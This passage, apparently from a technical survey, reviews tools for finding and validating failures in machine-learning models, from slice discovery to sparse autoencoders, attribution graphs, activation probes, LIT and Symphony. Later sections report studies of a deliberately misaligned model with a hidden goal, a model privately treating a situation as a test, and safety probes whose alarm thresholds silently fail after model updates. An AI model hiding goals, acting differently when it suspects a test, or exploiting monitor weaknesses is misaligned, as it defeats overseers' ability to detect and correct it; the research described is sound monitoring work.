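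The results were less clear for chest X-rays. d'Eon and colleagues recognised two problem groups (images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast) but lacked the radiology expertise to interpret the others. The method also depends on what the model has learned to represent. If a bird classifier relies on the background, its embeddings may mostly describe backgrounds, so a search through them may not separate the types of bird.

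Domino takes its embeddings from a separate model such as CLIP, which learned from pictures and their captions and places both in the same space. It therefore needs only black-box access to the classifier. Domino sorts the inputs into clusters by fitting a statistical model, in which the probability of an input belonging to cluster j is proportional to

P(j) × P(embedding | j) × P(label | j)^γ × P(prediction | j)^γ

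A larger γ makes the errors in each cluster more uniform in kind but the inputs less alike. To describe a cluster, Domino takes its average embedding, subtracts the average embedding for the most common class, and finds the closest match among thousands of phrases. If a bird detector raises false alarms on pictures of empty sky, the best match should be a word like "sky".

### How many planted failures do the methods find?

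Nobody has a full list of a real model's failures, so researchers plant some and count how many a method recovers. Eyuboglu and colleagues set up 1,235 tests with photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each test, either a type of input was rare in the training data, many of its labels were wrong, or the class was correlated with something irrelevant. Their method, Domino, recovered 36% of the planted groups, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top-ranked description was the group's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the kind of failure.

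On photographs with a planted correlation, simply splitting the data into the cells of the confusion matrix worked better than Domino's clustering. For real trained classifiers, embeddings from a model trained only on images did as well as CLIP's, so CLIP's training on captions helped Domino describe slices more than find them.

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022) independently tested both methods in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*. They trained models to detect squares in simple drawings and planted failures by mislabelling certain training images, such as those that also contained a circle. They did the same with real photographs, using groups such as "elephants with people". They also tested their own method, PlaneSpot, which reduces the classifier's embeddings to two dimensions before clustering them.

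| Method | Planted failures found in drawings | Planted failures found in photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 79% | 14% |
| Domino | 64% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 48% |

The fall is larger than it looks, because the test on photographs was more lenient. A failure in the photograph test counted as found if the method's groups covered half of it, while the drawing test required 80% coverage. All the methods did worse when a model had several planted failures, often because they merged two into one group. Most also did worse on narrower failures.

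Real failures may be easier or harder to find than ones created with wrong labels. Still, finding no failing slices is weak evidence that a model has none. D'Eon et al. and Eyuboglu et al. both warn that their tools could give users a false sense of security.

### Describing failures in words

Newer methods are designed to find groups that are more specific and easier to understand. In one comparison on face photographs, *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) identified a failing group of women with vintage styles, while the only evident common feature in Domino's second-worst group was that the faces were female. A developer can act more easily on the first description, though a single example doesn't show that the method is generally better.

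According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER compares the average embedding of the images a model got right with that of the images it got wrong, then retrieves sentences that describe the difference. In *GH-ESD* (2025), a language model proposes reasons for failure, and a second model that can interpret images checks them against particular regions of the pictures. GH-ESD is designed for models that locate objects, which can make both a correct and an incorrect detection in the same photograph. Its benchmark uses expert-annotated failures of real detectors, so it avoids the doubts about planted failures.

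People can also guide the search. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (2025), an algorithm chooses some inputs, a person says whether each one belongs to a suspected slice, and the algorithm uses the answers to find the rest of the slice. The experiments cover failures in classifying toxic text.

Precision at 10, the usual measure of success, can overstate how well these methods work. It measures how many of the ten inputs that best fit a discovered slice belong to the planted one. If the planted slice consists of zebra photographs and a method returns 200 photographs, only 50 of them of zebras, its precision at 10 is still perfect as long as the top ten all show zebras. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which builds slices from recognisable concepts, also measures the share of the whole group that belongs to the planted slice, which is 25% in this example. But a method that returned only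 ten of a thousand zebra photographs, and nothing else, would score perfectly on both measures, so a fair test should also measure how much of the planted slice the method covers, as Plumb and colleagues do.

### From a discovered slice to a validation rule

A discovered slice is a hypothesis about where a model fails. Plumb and colleagues describe a model that correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors might return only the other 10%, and a user who labels this group "zebras with people" would conclude that the model always fails on such photographs. To test the hypothesis, the user has to collect new photographs that fit the description and measure the model's accuracy on them.

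Slice Finder and SliceLine avoid this mistake because their slices include every record that meets the conditions, whether the model got it right or wrong. But they pick the worst of many slices, so the error rate in those slices will often be lower on new data.

If the failure is real, someone still has to decide what performance is acceptable. FairVis can show that COMPAS has a higher false positive rate for African-American men than for other groups, but it can't determine how large a gap a court should tolerate. Some failures may not need fixing. For example, one spotlight on a general image classifier contained pictures of people at work, and it was unclear whether the right label was the person, the task or an object in the picture.

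Cabrera and colleagues designed Zeno for the next step, in which users save a suspected slice and set a threshold for it. Of the 18 practitioners they interviewed, only two were exploring automated ways to discover errors, and both still relied mainly on feedback from people.

The choice of rule also depends on what the model is for. A company that sells the English sentiment model to Spanish-speaking customers might require 85% accuracy on Spanish reviews, which it can check only if the reviews are labelled for sentiment. A company that serves only English speakers could instead require the system to reject reviews in other languages, which it can test without those labels.

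## What do tools that look inside a model show?

The search that turned up Spanish reviews located a failure of the English sentiment model, but it couldn't show what happens inside the model when it processes one. White-box tools are meant to show this. They read a model's internal values, usually its activations, and display them visually. An activation is just a number, and users can interpret it only if they know which part of the network produced it. These tools therefore depend much more on the model's architecture, the arrangement of its layers and connections, than the What-If Tool does.

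### Recurrent and image networks

In the mid-2010s, many language models were recurrent neural networks. Such a network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a list of numbers, its hidden state, which it updates at every word:

hₜ = RNN(xₜ, hₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the current word in numerical form and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous word. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, present a tool that draws each number in the hidden state as a line running across the text. It takes its name from the LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. A user starts with a guess about what the network has learned and follows these steps:

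1. The user selects a phrase, such as "a little prince", and sets a threshold, such as 0.3. The tool picks out the cells (the individual numbers in the hidden state) that stay at or above the threshold for the whole phrase.
2. The user can narrow the selection by raising the threshold, or by requiring the cells to be below it on the word before or after the phrase.
3. The tool searches the rest of the data for stretches of text in which the same cells are active. It ranks them by how many cells they share with the selection and lists the top 50.

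Strobelt and colleagues tried this on a network with 650 cells per layer that had learned to predict the next word in newspaper text. When they selected "a very marked improvement", the matches they show were all noun phrases, although they began with different words. Selecting "has invited" brought up verb phrases. This suggests that the network had learned to distinguish noun phrases from verb phrases without any training in grammar, but the tool "cannot confirm or deny" such a hypothesis. They tested it outside the tool by computing which cells were active for every noun and verb phrase in an annotated dataset, and found that the two kinds of phrase formed separate groups.

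A researcher training a model to predict where proteins bind to DNA used LSTMVis more like a debugger. He noticed that one layer used very few of its cells and that another contained artefacts from a badly aligned layer. To recognise these patterns as faults, he had to know how the layers should have behaved.

LSTMVis accepts hidden states from any software framework, but it is useful only for networks that keep a state as they process a sequence. A loan model that processes an applicant's whole record at once has no such state for LSTMVis to plot.

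Image networks of that period were mostly convolutional. They slide small filters over a picture, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. *Summit* (Hohman, Park and colleagues, 2019) treats each filter as a neuron. For a chosen class, it finds the neurons that respond most strongly across many images, estimates which ones influence which in the next layer, and draws the result as a graph. The paper demonstrates this on InceptionV1, a classifier that accurately recognises the tench, a yellow-brown fish. The graph for tench contains neurons for scales and for fish, but also one for hands holding a fish, presumably because anglers photograph their catch.

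CNNVis, an earlier tool, drew groups of similar neurons in a convolutional network as a graph. ActiVis, developed at Facebook, let users define subsets of the data and compare how strongly each neuron responded to them.

Spinner, Fürst and El-Assady (2024), in *iNNspector*, describe a trade-off between general and specialised tools. General systems such as TensorBoard suit many kinds of model but allow only shallow debugging, while specialised tools allow a thorough investigation but transfer poorly to other data, architectures and tasks. Their tool, iNNspector, records data throughout a model's development and lets the user move from comparing several models down to inspecting a single neuron. They also note that in deep learning, unlike in ordinary software, there is often no definite connection between an error and its source. A developer who finds an odd neuron may still not know whether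 to change the architecture, the training data or nothing.

### Dashboards of features

Most language models are now transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. In every layer, attention heads bring in information from other tokens, and a block of neurons called an MLP processes each token separately. Strobelt and colleagues already found it hard to analyse more than 500 cells together, and Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small transformer from Meta, has 4,096 numbers per token at each of its 32 layers.

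Single neurons are also hard to read. Google PAIR explains that one neuron may respond to many different things, possibly because models need to represent more features than they have neurons. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a long list:

activation ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each dᵢ is a fixed direction the autoencoder has learned for one feature, and fᵢ is the strength of that feature on the current token. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Training balances how accurately the sum reproduces the activation against how many features it uses.

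The public website Neuronpedia has a dashboard for each feature. The dashboard shows the passages on which the feature was most active, the tokens it makes more likely, and how often it is active. Users can also test the feature on their own text. One autoencoder for layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B has 131,072 features, one of which Neuronpedia labels "priorities". Another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, wrote this label based on the passages with the highest activations. The label is a guess, so users should test the feature on other text before relying on the label.

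A dashboard is meaningful only for the layer on which its autoencoder was trained. For a new model, researchers have to train new autoencoders, run a large amount of text through them and relabel every feature. To cover several layers, they usually train one autoencoder per layer.

Coverage in 2026 is broad but uneven:

- In January, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026), in *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, announced more than 64 million features for ten versions of Google's Gemma 3, with some labels still to come.
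- In June, Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, listed autoencoders for 14 models from the Gemma 4, Olmo 3, Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families, but only for one layer of each.
- Neuronpedia's *Fall update* had already added OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in November 2025.

All of these models have public weights. Outsiders can't build dashboards for a closed model, because they can't read its activations.

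An unusual transformer takes more work to add. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, describe adding one that OpenAI had trained only on Python code. Its positive and negative activations both carry meaning, so they designed a dashboard that shows both. The existing labelling program kept returning descriptions as general as "snippets of code", so they wrote a new one. They also had to strip the sample code of words that were absent from the model's training data.

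Some researchers now doubt that the second network is necessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that one can read neurons directly. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimates, from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90% have one main job and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He calls this a working hypothesis, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion study that Cammarata co-wrote, also finds that short descriptions fit neurons well. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. If these results hold up, supporting a new model will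 require labelling its neurons but not training an autoencoder. In November 2026, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* announced 8.6 million neurons for nine models.

HeadVis visualises attention heads by drawing lines from each token to the earlier tokens that a head attends to. In Lin and Chanin's example, a text repeats the name of a beetle species. When the name appears again, one head attends to the token that followed the current one in the previous occurrence, which helps the model continue the name. HeadVis needs no second network and covers more than 36,000 heads in 37 models, but it cannot be used on models without attention.

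### Attribution graphs

While a dashboard describes one feature across many texts, an attribution graph shows which features led to others, and to the model's answer, on a single text. In a well-known example, a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph runs from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin", which suggests that the model works out the state as an intermediate step.

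To draw such a graph, researchers first need transcoders. These resemble sparse autoencoders, but they imitate what an MLP does to its input instead of reproducing an activation. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) explains the procedure. The software replaces each MLP with its transcoder and adds an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the imitation, so that the total stays correct for this particular text. It then calculates how much each feature directly contributes to later ones:

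A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

Here aₛ is the strength of the source feature, and w(s→t) is how much the target changes for each unit of the source. A feature with a strength of 4 and a weight of 0.5 therefore adds 2 to its target. Finally, the software removes nodes and edges with little influence, because the full graph would be unreadable.

The error terms also appear in the graph as nodes, but they have no label, so any influence that passes through them goes unexplained. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features to save memory. *CodeCircuit* (2026), which uses attribution graphs to judge whether generated code is correct, skips prompts longer than 550 characters, roughly the length of a short paragraph. The research round-up *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights July 25* (2025) reports that attribution graphs worked on several models but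 could explain only a minority of prompts.

Someone also has to interpret the finished graph, usually by grouping related features and naming the groups. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses a language model to do this and gets useful labels on 15 reference graphs. However, its method ignores each feature's position in the model and how features influence one another, both of which human experts consider.

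The main program for drawing these graphs, circuit-tracer, used to support only selected models. Since January 2026, Chanin and colleagues write, it has worked with any model in Transformers, a widely used software library, as long as the user supplies a short mapping of the names of the model's parts. The model also needs transcoders, which have to be trained if none exist. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained a set for Gemma 3 4B in order to trace how that model handles pictures. Standard graphs also treat attention as fixed, so they don't show why a token drew on one earlier word and not another. Lin and colleagues have added graphs with attention features, but these need another set of trained components, and in April 2026 they were available for only one model, Qwen3-1.7B.

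### Libraries that expose activations

Users who want to write their own analysis can read the activations directly in code. Neuronpedia's library interp-engine gives 34 points inside a transformer the same names in every architecture, so a script written for one model needs few changes for another. Lin (2026) reports in *Introducing: interp-engine* that his team has checked the library's output on more than 50 models, from GPT-2 to Gemma 4. Another library, nnsight, can also change activations while the model runs.

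The software that serves large models to users is fast partly because it does not pause to output internal values, called activations. Goodfire's *Interpretability infra at frontier scale* describes modifying such software to also collect activations from the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 Thinking. Lin built interp-engine on similar software and measured more than 40 times the throughput of the Transformers library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Speed matters if a developer wants to check activations on every request and not only on a few examples.

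### Tracing misaligned answers to features

On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes using a sparse autoencoder to find out why a model gave misaligned answers, meaning answers expressing harmful intentions that its developers did not want. The researchers collected 35 pairs of the model's answers, each with one good and one bad answer to the same prompt. They estimated how much each feature had contributed to each answer, ranked the features by the difference in contribution between bad and good answers, and kept the top 100. Because both answers in a pair respond to the same prompt, the contributions of features that only reflect the topic should largely cancel out.

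The researchers interpreted the features by looking up which tokens each one most resembled. The closest matches included "outrage" for the feature ranked first, "murdering" for the second, "fraudulent" for the fourth and "hacker" for the eleventh. A feature can resemble sinister words without causing bad answers, so they measured its effect on answers separately.

The design only works when someone has already sorted the answers into good and bad, so it can help explain a known failure but would not have discovered this one. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights March 25* (2025), an earlier round-up, covers an experiment in which teams looked for the hidden goal of a deliberately misaligned model. A team with only ordinary API access failed to find it. Researchers who already knew the goal later compared eight techniques and found the analysis of autoencoder features among the most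 effective, but searching the features by keyword required knowing what to look for.

Tools that describe activations in words might reduce that problem. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together, one to describe an activation and the other to reconstruct it from the description alone. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model took a situation to be a test, although its written output did not mention this. The auditors corroborated the finding with other methods. Corroboration is useful because the training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Each new model also needs its own pair of trained copies.

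### From a picture to a pass or fail

A developer can require 90% accuracy on Portuguese emails without knowing how the spam filter works. A similar rule about the filter's internals would have to specify which activation is wrong, and hardly anyone has a specification for that. The neuron for hands in Summit's graph, for example, may be harmless in an app for anglers but a serious weakness in a system that counts fish under water. A developer who is worried about it would do better to measure accuracy on pictures without hands, which requires only black-box access. The graph is useful here because it suggests which pictures to collect.

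If someone does know what pattern to look for, they can turn it into a check. The usual way is an activation probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations. A linear probe calculates

score = w · h + b

where h is the list of activations and the weights w and b come from training on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless prompts. The developer picks a threshold, and any prompt that scores at or above it fails the check. This fits the definition of a validation rule, with the activations as part of the context c.

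AI companies increasingly want such checks. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully decomposing models into understandable parts. It now prioritises work that can help with safety within 18 months, including monitoring activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. Lindsey worries that as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, people who only read the text will miss more. Google's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes usefully complement classifiers that read the text for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Both the probes and the classifiers had trouble with inputs that differed from their training data.

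A single neuron can also serve as a detector without any training. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that selected neurons generally detect harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than a classifier trained on labelled examples.

Researchers often judge probes by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. But AUROC doesn't measure performance at a particular alarm threshold, so a probe with a high AUROC can be useless as an alarm. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents and found an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, the probe detected none of the 38 harmful cases. This can happen when every harmful case scores above 92%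 of the harmless ones but below the other 8%. The AUROC is then 0.92, but any threshold that only 5% of harmless cases exceed is too high to catch any harmful ones. The test had fewer harmful cases than planned, but a probe that detected 10% of harmful cases would miss all 38 only about 2% of the time.

False alarms add up when a probe checks an agent at every step, as they do across Slice Finder's many tests. A probe with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm at each of 20 steps will interrupt 18% of harmless tasks. In the same study, thresholds meant to allow a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 19% to 20% on new cases.

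Probes tolerate some technical changes. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) trained 768 probes and found that, for a fixed prompt, changing the model's numerical precision or processing more prompts at once did no harm. Replacing the model is riskier. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the model without changing the probe. The share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons, which covered 16 updates of public models, and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

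The AUROC never moved by more than 0.0058 in these comparisons, so a developer who watched only that number would have missed the change. An update can raise the scores of harmful and harmless prompts together, which preserves their order but pushes more harmless prompts over the threshold. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, an upward shift of 1.3 standard deviations raises the share over the threshold from 1% to 15%.

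The developer can correct the false-alarm rate without new labels by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. This brought the rate back to its target in the nine comparisons for which Shire and Kim report this correction. It doesn't show how many harmful prompts the probe still catches, which the developer can only measure with prompts already known to be harmful.

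## Why are so many tools built for one type of model?

Summit draws the filters of convolutional networks, and LSTMVis plots the hidden states of recurrent ones. A lender whose loan model is a decision tree can use neither. Practitioners complained about such mismatches in interviews with Cabrera and colleagues. *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?* (Subramonyam and Hullman, 2023) offers broader evidence from 52 papers that present visual tools for machine learning.

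### A survey of 52 tools

Subramonyam and Hullman began with 259 papers from an earlier survey of visualisation conferences and journals from 2010 to 2020. They added 155 more through a keyword search of the same venues for 2020 to 2022. They kept papers that presented an interactive tool, described how a person could use it to change a model or its data, stated design goals, and included some form of evaluation. This left 76 papers, of which they sampled 52.

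More than half of the 52 tools target just two neural architectures, with 20 built for convolutional networks and 8 for recurrent networks. Another 7 are for methods based on decision trees, and 3 are for deep neural networks in general. Most of the others cover less common types, such as networks that process graphs.

The counts probably overstate how restricted the tools are, because the survey lists each tool with the model used in its paper's examples, and the tool may accept others. For example, it lists the What-If Tool with a linear model and RuleMatrix with a neural network, although both need only a model's inputs and outputs.

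The sample also misses some of the most general tools, because it covers only visualisation venues. Tenney, Wexler and colleagues (2020) presented *The Language Interpretability Tool* at a conference on language processing, and Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues (2022) presented *Symphony* at one on human-computer interaction. Both tools were designed to support many kinds of model. The sample ends in 2022, before most tools for large language models appeared. A newer sample would probably contain many tools for transformers and few for recurrent networks.

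The survey found little testing to support claims that a tool will work elsewhere. Machine-learning experts helped plan the tool in half of the papers, and experts from the field where people would use it helped in only five. These planning studies had between 2 and 20 participants, and in three papers the experts were the authors themselves. Several teams later asked the same experts to evaluate the finished tool.

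The data was familiar too. Nine papers used ImageNet (a large collection of labelled photographs), seven used CIFAR-10 (small pictures), and six used MNIST (handwritten digits). Researchers know these datasets so well that a tool can look successful by displaying a pattern they already expected. CNNVis's developers found MNIST too simple to teach them much about diagnosing a model.

Most papers describe one to three cases in which the tool seemed to help, and only 19 of the 52 report what happened to a model after someone acted on what the tool showed. Subramonyam and Hullman compare such a case to an existence proof. It shows that the tool can help once, but not that it improves models on average. It is even weaker evidence that the tool would help with other types of model, yet some papers implied that their designs would carry over with more engineering. In Stanford HAI's *Shortcomings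 of Visualizations for Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2023), Subramonyam warns against expecting a tool to work in several fields without testing it there.

Whether a claim goes beyond its evidence is partly a matter of judgement. Subramonyam and Hullman coded five papers together and then divided the sample between them, so the coding of most papers depends on one reader. The counts of datasets and participants are less open to dispute.

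### Four causes

A tool that displays specific parts of a model only works on models that have those parts. DeepEyes, one of the tools in the survey, shows how strongly each filter in a convolutional network responds to each class. In one example, a filter that responded to the digit 5 also responded strongly to the digit 3, a sign that the filter's layer could not fully separate the two. BaobabView displays a decision tree and lets users edit it, and in one case they made a tree much smaller with little change in accuracy. More programming would not make either tool useful for the other's model, because a decision tree has no filters and a convolutional network has no branches to prune.

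Other displays require a particular kind of output rather than access to the model's internals. A common example is the ROC curve, which plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (the share of actual negatives that the model flags) at every possible threshold. The area under this curve is the AUROC. The invented spam filter caught 160 of 200 spam emails and wrongly flagged 20 of 800 legitimate ones, which gives one point on the curve, at 80% sensitivity and a 2.5% false positive rate. A model that predicts apartment prices has no positives or negatives, so it has no ROC curve. A model with three classes has no single pair of rates either. A developer can draw one curve per class and treat the other classes as negatives, but the tool has to offer that option.

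Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *auditor*, describe a substitute that works for numeric predictions, the REC curve. It shows the share of predictions whose error is no larger than a given tolerance. If a model misses four apartment prices by €50, €100, €300 and €800 per square metre, the curve is at 50% for a tolerance of €100 and at 75% for €300. Tools for classifiers also depend on how the classes are organised. Symphony has one confusion matrix for two classes and another for classes that form a hierarchy, such as terriers within dogs. Bäuerle and colleagues added the second mainly because one team at Apple needed it.

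The type of data also restricts tools, because a user has to see or hear the input to inspect a mistake. Bäuerle and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at Apple, whose teams worked with tables, images, audio, video and three-dimensional point clouds. One examined images by looking through icons in a file browser. Symphony could display images at first, and its developers added audio after teams in other fields asked for more data types. A developer has to write a function to render each new type. A tool that can't render audio is of little help with a speech model, even if it can calculate the model's accuracy.

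The last cause is how researchers work. Subramonyam and Hullman observe that many of the papers resemble design studies, in which researchers choose a specific problem that certain experts face, build a tool for it and report what they learned. This is a reasonable way to discover new designs, but it leads to a paper about one design, and nobody has to adapt the tool when a new architecture appears. This explanation is more speculative than the others because the survey did not measure what journals or employers reward.

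The history of Symphony's code is at least consistent with this explanation. The public repository, Apple's *Symphony* (2023), went online in July 2023, more than a year after the paper. According to an index that last checked it in January 2025, the latest change was made on 11 August 2023, two weeks after it opened. Apple may have continued to develop the tool internally, but outsiders who wanted support for another kind of model would have had to add it themselves.

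### How LIT chooses its displays

Tenney and colleagues built the Language Interpretability Tool (LIT) at PAIR, a Google research team, to spare developers the days of work it can take to switch tools or adapt research code. LIT runs in a browser, and its features include a confusion matrix, a metrics table, an input editor and an attention display. The same version works with different types of model because the user writes a small Python wrapper that runs the model and declares the type of every input and output field.

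Tenney and colleagues illustrate this with textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The declarations look like this, with LIT's type names in brackets:

| Declared for | Field | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | premise | text (TextSegment) |
| Dataset | hypothesis | text (TextSegment) |
| Dataset | label | one of a list of classes (MulticlassLabel) |
| Model input | premise | text (TextSegment) |
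| Model input | hypothesis | text (TextSegment) |
| Model output | probas | a probability for each class (MulticlassPreds) |

PAIR's *LIT Python API* explains the last declaration's two further parts. "vocab" lists the class names in order, and "parent" names the field that holds the correct answers.

Suppose the premise is "A woman is playing the violin", the hypothesis is "A woman is making music", and the label is "entailment". The model returns the probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. LIT then evaluates the answer in four steps:

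1. The metrics component searches the model's declared outputs for the type MulticlassPreds and finds "probas".
2. It looks up the class names in "vocab", which here are entailment, neutral and contradiction. The second probability is the highest, so the prediction is "neutral".
3. It reads "parent", which points to the dataset's "label" field, and finds "entailment" there.
4. The two differ, so it counts an error.

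None of these steps depends on how the model works inside. LIT offers the same metrics and confusion matrix display for a recurrent network and a transformer with the same declarations. If a wrapper also returns embeddings and declares them, LIT automatically plots them; otherwise, it hides the plot. LIT can therefore include white-box displays without requiring every model to support them.

The tool relies on the declarations being right. If the developer had listed "neutral" before "entailment", LIT would have counted those three numbers as a correct answer. Unexpectedly low accuracy might alert the developer to the mistake, but a swap of two rare classes could easily go unnoticed.

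Tenney and colleagues demonstrate LIT on three quite different tasks, starting with sentiment analysis. Their classifier correctly labelled all 56 test reviews containing "not", including the negative review "It's not the ultimate depression-era gangster movie." When they deleted "not" in the editor, the prediction became strongly positive. When they instead changed "ultimate" to "worst", it became mildly positive. The model therefore responded to the negation in this sentence rather than just counting negative words.

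In the second example, a model had to decide whether a pronoun referred to a person named by occupation, such as "the technician", or to someone else in the sentence, such as "the customer". Tenney and colleagues selected sentences in which the pronoun referred to the worker and fewer than 25% of workers in that occupation are women. The model was right for 83% of the male pronouns but only 37.5% of the female ones. Tenney and colleagues found this gap with LIT's general controls for slicing data and did not need a special fairness tool.

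The third task is summarising news articles. A model had wrongly written that a cricketer was replaced as captain "by former captain", so Tenney and colleagues retrieved the 25 most similar examples from the training data. The word "captain" appeared in them 34 times and "former" 16 times, which suggests the model had picked up the phrase from its training. This search compared embeddings from inside the model and required an index of the training data. Someone with only black-box access could have repeated the first two investigations but not this one.

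### The costs of LIT's approach

At publication, LIT's interface could handle about 10,000 examples at once, far fewer than tools that calculate metrics without an interactive display. Tenney and colleagues also state that methods which manipulate parts of the model need more code in LIT than in tools that work closely with one software framework. Their example is integrated gradients, which estimates how much each word contributed to a prediction. It replaces the input's embeddings with a neutral baseline, moves them back to their real values in small steps, and adds up the gradients along the way. The code connecting the model to LIT must therefore let LIT feed in altered embeddings and read out gradients, whereas a confusion matrix needs only the model's final output.

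Some libraries reduce this work for their own users. TransformerLens, a library for studying the internals of transformers, provides ready-made dataset wrappers for LIT in *transformer_lens.lit.dataset*. A developer can define a new type for a model with a new kind of output, but someone then has to write components that can interpret it.

In December 2022, PAIR announced on its mailing list that the L in LIT would now stand for "Learning". According to PAIR's *Releases*, the new name was meant to reflect support for images and tables, which PAIR describes as "preliminary" on its website, *Learning Interpretability Tool*. LIT has also moved towards large language models. The notes for version 1.3, copied on SourceForge (2024), mention tools for debugging prompts for Gemini, Gemma, Llama and Mistral models.

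Development has slowed since. Google's *lit-nlp 1.3.1* (2024), released on 20 December 2024, was still the current version on PyPI's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)* page in November 2026. The project page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, still describes the tool as "under active development by a small team". Version 1.3.1 requires a version of NumPy, the standard Python library for numerical work, below 2.0. A developer whose model needs a newer NumPy would have to run the model separately and connect LIT to it over a network, which LIT allows.

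Google's recommendations are circular. TensorBoard refers users of the unsupported What-If Tool to LIT, while LIT's website recommends the What-If Tool to people who want to explore general-purpose models.

### Tools that use only recorded results

Symphony avoids most of the wrapper by never running the model. Each of its displays, which Bäuerle and colleagues call components, receives three things:

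- a table with one row per input, which can hold labels and the model's outputs
- the user's current filters, groups and selections
- the location of the original files, such as images or recordings

Any model can fill in such a table, so a component written for one project can serve another. Components also work together, so if a user selects a group of duplicate photographs in one, a confusion matrix can highlight the same photographs. The first version has 11 components, one of which is based on FairVis.

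Symphony's components run both in notebooks and on web pages because five of the nine people in the Apple interviews said they didn't use tools that were unavailable where they worked. One said they would not immediately use a tool that took more than five or ten minutes to set up. Bäuerle and colleagues then tried Symphony with three teams at Apple. The teams found duplicates, wrong labels and model weaknesses they had not known about, though all three had helped to design the tool.

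The drawback is that Symphony's components have no access to the model. The What-If Tool lets a user edit an applicant's income and see the new score, but in Symphony someone has to run the model again and update the table. Three of the 11 components also need embeddings from a neural network to look for duplicates, unusual inputs and clusters. In exchange, Symphony can handle millions of inputs, although hundreds of millions exceed the browser's memory.

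The auditor package for R, a programming language popular with statisticians, needs even less information. It works with any model that returns a number and bases most of its plots on the residuals, the differences between the correct values and the predictions:

residual = y − ŷ

For a two-class model, y is 0 or 1 and ŷ is the score. A spam email with a score of 0.03 has a residual of 0.97.

Statisticians have long used residual plots to check linear models. Gosiewska and Biecek point out that most of these plots make sense for any model, yet developers often skip them for complex ones. Some earlier software made the plots harder to use because it supported only certain models. The R package ggfortify, for instance, draws diagnostic plots for many kinds of model but not for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees.

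To show what residuals can add, Gosiewska and Biecek trained a linear model and a random forest on artificial apartment prices. The two had almost the same root mean square error, a common measure of the size of a model's errors. Models can have the same root mean square error but very different patterns of error. For example, it is 3 for a model that is always off by 3, and also for one that is exactly right three times out of four and off by 6 the fourth time. Similarly, the linear model's residuals formed two groups with none near zero, which suggests that it had missed some pattern in the data, while most of the random forest's residuals were small but some were large. The random forest also tended to underestimate expensive apartments and overestimate cheap ones.

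The *auditor* package (Gosiewska, Biecek and colleagues, 2023) analyses residuals, which are calculated by subtracting the prediction from the correct answer. This rules out translations and summaries unless someone first gives them a numerical score. Some of the package's charts, including the ROC curve, also work only for classifiers. The latest version, 1.3.5, came out in October 2023.

### How far the claim holds

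Tenney and colleagues list the What-If Tool both among the "general-purpose" tools and among those that often work with only a narrow range of models. Both descriptions are fair, because the tool accepts a classifier of any architecture but can't evaluate a translation.

Black-box tools are limited more by the task than by the model's architecture. Manifold, the What-If Tool, Symphony and auditor can all compare a decision tree with a neural network, provided both produce the same kind of output for the same kind of data. But displays for two-class scores don't suit text or detected objects, and even LIT, which covers more tasks than the others, needs a suitable component for each kind of output.

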